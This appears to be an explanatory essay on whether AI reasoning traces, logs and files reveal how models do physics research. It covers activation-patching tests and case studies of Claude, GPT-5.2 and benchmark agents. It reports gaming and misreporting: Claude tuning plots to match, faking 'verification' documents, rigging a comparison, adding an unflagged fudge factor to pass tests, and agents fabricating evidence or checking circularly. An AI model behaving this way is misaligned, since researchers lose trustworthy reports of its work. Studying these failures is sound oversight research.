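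The decisive test uses a second problem with the same answer, such as a = 3 + b, b = 2 + 1. Merin took the hidden states that follow the equation for b in the second problem and put them into the first. If those states carried b = 3 forward, the first problem should now give 1 + 3 = 4, which isn't the answer to either problem. The predicted change occurred in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the hidden states at the digit that differed between the two equations had the expected effect in 88–90% of pairs. The model evidently didn't carry b forward as a separate value, although a probe could read it.

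In a variant where the paired problems had different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, so the model may start to form the answer itself slightly before writing it, mostly at the preceding equals sign. All these results are for direct answers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, Merin's tests couldn't determine whether it had b beforehand.

These results weaken the case that *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* makes for hidden solutions, since information that can produce an answer after a transplant may play no part in producing one in the original run. They affect *Reasoning Theater* less. Its forced answers show that R1 can use the early answer when interrupted, but not that its final answer, thousands of tokens later, came from the early one. To test that, researchers would have to replace the early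 answer in the hidden states and let the trace continue.

No one seems to have run such a test on a physics trace, but the block problem shows how it could work. If a model writes the derivation from forces while it relies on energy, its hidden states should contain the 5-metre drop, which the trace never mentions. Researchers could change that value to 2.5 metres in the hidden states without changing the text. If the model then answered 7.0 m/s, even though the trace still gave an acceleration of 4.9 m/s², this would show that it had used the drop. Researchers would first have to check that they hadn't also changed the slope's length or angle, because halving the length would give 7.0 m/s as well.

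## What physicists saw when models did research with them

A research project that lasts for days gives a reader much more to compare a model's trace with than a single physics problem does, because the model runs programs, saves files and revises drafts. If the model reports that a theoretical curve agrees with a simulation, a physicist can open the script that drew the plot to see what went into it. The files show what the model did but not why, so a physicist can use them to detect a false report of the work more easily than an unfaithful trace.

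Two studies of automated research, neither specific to physics, suggest that logs and code help people check the resulting papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that auditors who saw only the finished papers detected four kinds of fault at close to chance level, and that they did much better with logs and code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine research agents, which are models that can run programs and use other tools. Most of the unsupported numbers in the agents' papers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Someone who only searched the agents' files for such a number would find it and might wrongly accept the claim.

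### A particle physics calculation by Claude

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a full research calculation. He described the experience on Anthropic's website in March 2026. The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. It is 0 when the particles fly out along a single line and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. For three massless particles,

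C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

where each x is proportional to a particle's energy and the three add up to 2. C is largest when every x is 2/3, which gives 3/4. A higher value requires a fourth particle, so the simplest approximation drops abruptly to zero at 3/4, and the next one goes to infinity just above it. Physicists call this point a Sudakov shoulder. To get a sensible prediction there, they add up the largest terms from every level of approximation. They start from a factorization formula, which splits the problem into the initial collision, the three jets of particles and the low-energy radiation.

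Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts. He didn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to paste in work by GPT and Gemini. The plan had 102 tasks, and Claude wrote up each one in its own file. The project took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens.

After three days Claude had a professional-looking draft, with plots that showed the theory matching a simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". He then found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

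For a later plot, Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band that combined the uncertainties from the collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude left out the collision uncertainty because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. By this stage, Claude was finding no more errors when he asked it to double-check. Schwartz writes that the plots were "too good", but he doesn't explain exactly how he established what Claude had done. He gives Claude's reason for dropping the collision uncertainty, so Claude presumably wrote it down somewhere. If it was in the trace, someone reading the trace as Claude worked could have caught the change before the plot existed.

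Claude also reported checks that it hadn't done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the simpler approximations, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. When he objected, Claude agreed that this was not verification. In another case, Claude had simplified a formula in its code so that one comparison succeeded automatically, and it took hours of debugging to find this.

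The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later calculation depended on this formula, whereas in the shorter solutions that physicists marked, most errors that accompanied a right answer had no effect on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that the part describing the jets was wrong. Once he told Claude to derive that part from first principles, it did so and corrected the rest. Finding the error took knowledge of the physics. Comparing Claude's report with its files would not have exposed it if both contained the same wrong formula.

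Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms.

Schwartz concludes that Claude "faked results" and hoped he wouldn't notice. The altered plots are good evidence that the results were misleading, but they don't show whether Claude hoped he wouldn't notice. Claude's admissions are weaker evidence than the plots, because he also found that Claude, when pressed long enough, would give whatever answer he seemed to want.

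His overall verdict is very favourable. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student, the level at which he places Claude. The paper contains a new factorization theorem, and he says it may be the most important he has written, "not for the physics, but for the method". He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he was unusually well placed to catch mistakes.

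Human reports of how a result was obtained can leave things out too. The abstract of *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) credits Claude with all the calculations, but Schwartz's account on Anthropic's website says that GPT solved the hardest integral and Claude incorporated the result.

### A correction factor that passed every test

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes a cosmology project from spring 2026 in which he supervised Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, over 12 working days and 57 sessions. Claude was writing a program that predicts how galaxies cluster, and automated tests compared the program's output with that of an established one. Claude began each session with no memory of the earlier ones, so a development log recorded each attempt and whether it worked. The log and the history of code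 changes are public.

For 33 sessions, Claude tried to correct six of the program's outputs, which were wrong by 8% to 86%. Its attempts in the log were sensible and methodical, and it repeated none of them. But none could succeed, because the motion of matter blurs the pattern of galaxies by an amount that depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight, and the program was structured as if the blurring were equal in every direction. Nguyen asked Claude to reconsider the structure, but it defended its design. After he named the missing physics, Claude rebuilt the program in one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%.

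Two outputs still failed their tests. Claude traced the problem to this formula:

P = P_smooth + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple

P measures how strongly matter clusters at the scale k. The ripples are a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe, and Σ sets how blurred they are. Claude multiplied the correction in brackets by a number, α, and tried values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, every output passed, and Claude saved this version as a fix. The project had a written rule against "fudge factors", but Claude treated α as an ordinary free parameter and didn't flag it.

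Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether it came from the established program. Claude confirmed that α had no basis in either. Setting α to zero pushed other errors above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that the formula still used the blurring that was equal in all directions. Three lines of code corrected this and made α unnecessary, 50 minutes after Claude had introduced it.

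Claude truthfully reported that the tests passed, and α appeared openly in the log. But α had no physical meaning, and neither the tests nor the log could show that. Nguyen says the patch would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. That is very likely, but he gives no figure for the error, and the tests he had set up for other universes weren't what exposed the problem.

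Nguyen counts 15 issues in the project and says that Claude resolved ten of them alone. His appendix seems to include the introduction of α among the ten, so nine is probably a fairer count. The log doesn't record who proposed each fix, and the session transcripts were gone by the time he checked, so he relied on his memory and on Claude's review of the log.

### A gluon formula found one way and proved another

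Schwartz objected when Claude presented guesses as derivations. Guessing itself is normal in theoretical physics, as long as a proof comes later, and the proof doesn't have to use the reasoning that led to the guess.

For example, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate the probability of an interaction. Many had assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (one of its two possible spin orientations) and all the others have positive helicity. The paper shows that it can be nonzero if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

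The human authors worked out the cases of up to six gluons by hand, and their six-gluon expression has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro then found much shorter forms for the case in which one gluon decays into the others. For three and four gluons they are

A₃ = ½ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)

A₄ = ¼ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. Each extra gluon adds another bracket and another factor of ½. GPT-5.2 Pro spotted this pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons, n, with n − 2 brackets. An internal version of GPT-5.2 spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

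The proof in the paper starts from a general rule that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones, rather than extending the pattern from the three- to six-gluon cases. It shows that almost all the terms in this rule vanish for this kind of decay, and that the one remaining term equals the conjectured formula.

People often guess a result before they prove it. Someone might notice that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9, and guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n². To prove it, they need only show that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, the next odd number. The proof shows that the formula is right but not how anyone found it, and the same is true of a valid derivation in a model's answer.

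The published proof may differ from the one the model wrote. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week breaking down the model's solution, checking it by hand and turning it into a paper. It also says the internal model proved GPT-5.2 Pro's answer, whereas OpenAI says the internal model came up with the formula too. Starting with the formula would have made the proof easier, because the model would have had a result to aim for. The model's trace might show whether it started with the formula, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement includes the trace.

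OpenAI released more about a follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) links to a transcript of the first exchange, in which GPT-5.2 Pro was given the gluon paper and adapted its result to gravitons. The researchers were surprised that the model chose to use the directed matrix-tree theorem, a result about networks. Since OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning, the transcript probably shows the prompts and replies, but not how the model chose the theorem.

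### Experts read 168 research attempts

Each of these accounts covers a single project, chosen by the same people who reported on it. Some of those involved also had an interest in the results. Anthropic published Schwartz's account of its own model, and two of the people who wrote the gluon paper work for OpenAI.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from 56 tasks that 42 physicists created from their own research. In each task, an agent receives a short brief, much like one from a supervisor, and has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 22 models: 27.4% of its attempts passed. Physicists also read 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and compared the papers with the agent's recorded actions and files.

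The physicists labelled only two attempts as containing fabricated evidence and none as trying to cheat the grading. Fabrication seems to have been much rarer than Schwartz's experience suggests. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model from another company, which may explain some of the difference. The physicists were also mainly looking for why attempts failed, so they may have missed some false claims.

A lack of rigour was far more common, affecting 48% of the attempts marked as failures. Often this was circular checking, in which the agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same mistake. In the block problem, a model that wrongly uses cos 30° in its derivation could use it again in a simulation and get 13 m/s both times. The log would show that the model had run a check, even though that check could not have caught the mistake.

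The model can fail in these ways and still be good at physics calculations. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished theoretical problems that each take leading physicists about a day. In *FrontierPhysics*, only about 20% of its attempts passed, even after the physicists corrected grading errors. The two tests have different standards, and an open-ended project also gives a model more chances to choose a poor method or accept a weak check.

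In a task about how certain polymers scatter radiation, all three attempts kept an incorrect rule for a sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. The papers presented the results as validated, although their appendices described the unresolved problem. A careful reader could catch this contradiction without seeing the trace or the log. In a task on neutron stars, the papers left out caveats that were in the code.

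The physicists say less about the agents' reasoning text, which for GPT-6 Astra was probably a summary. But they note that an agent sometimes showed in its reasoning that it was aware of an instruction and still failed to apply it properly. Someone who read only the paper might have thought the agent had overlooked the instruction.
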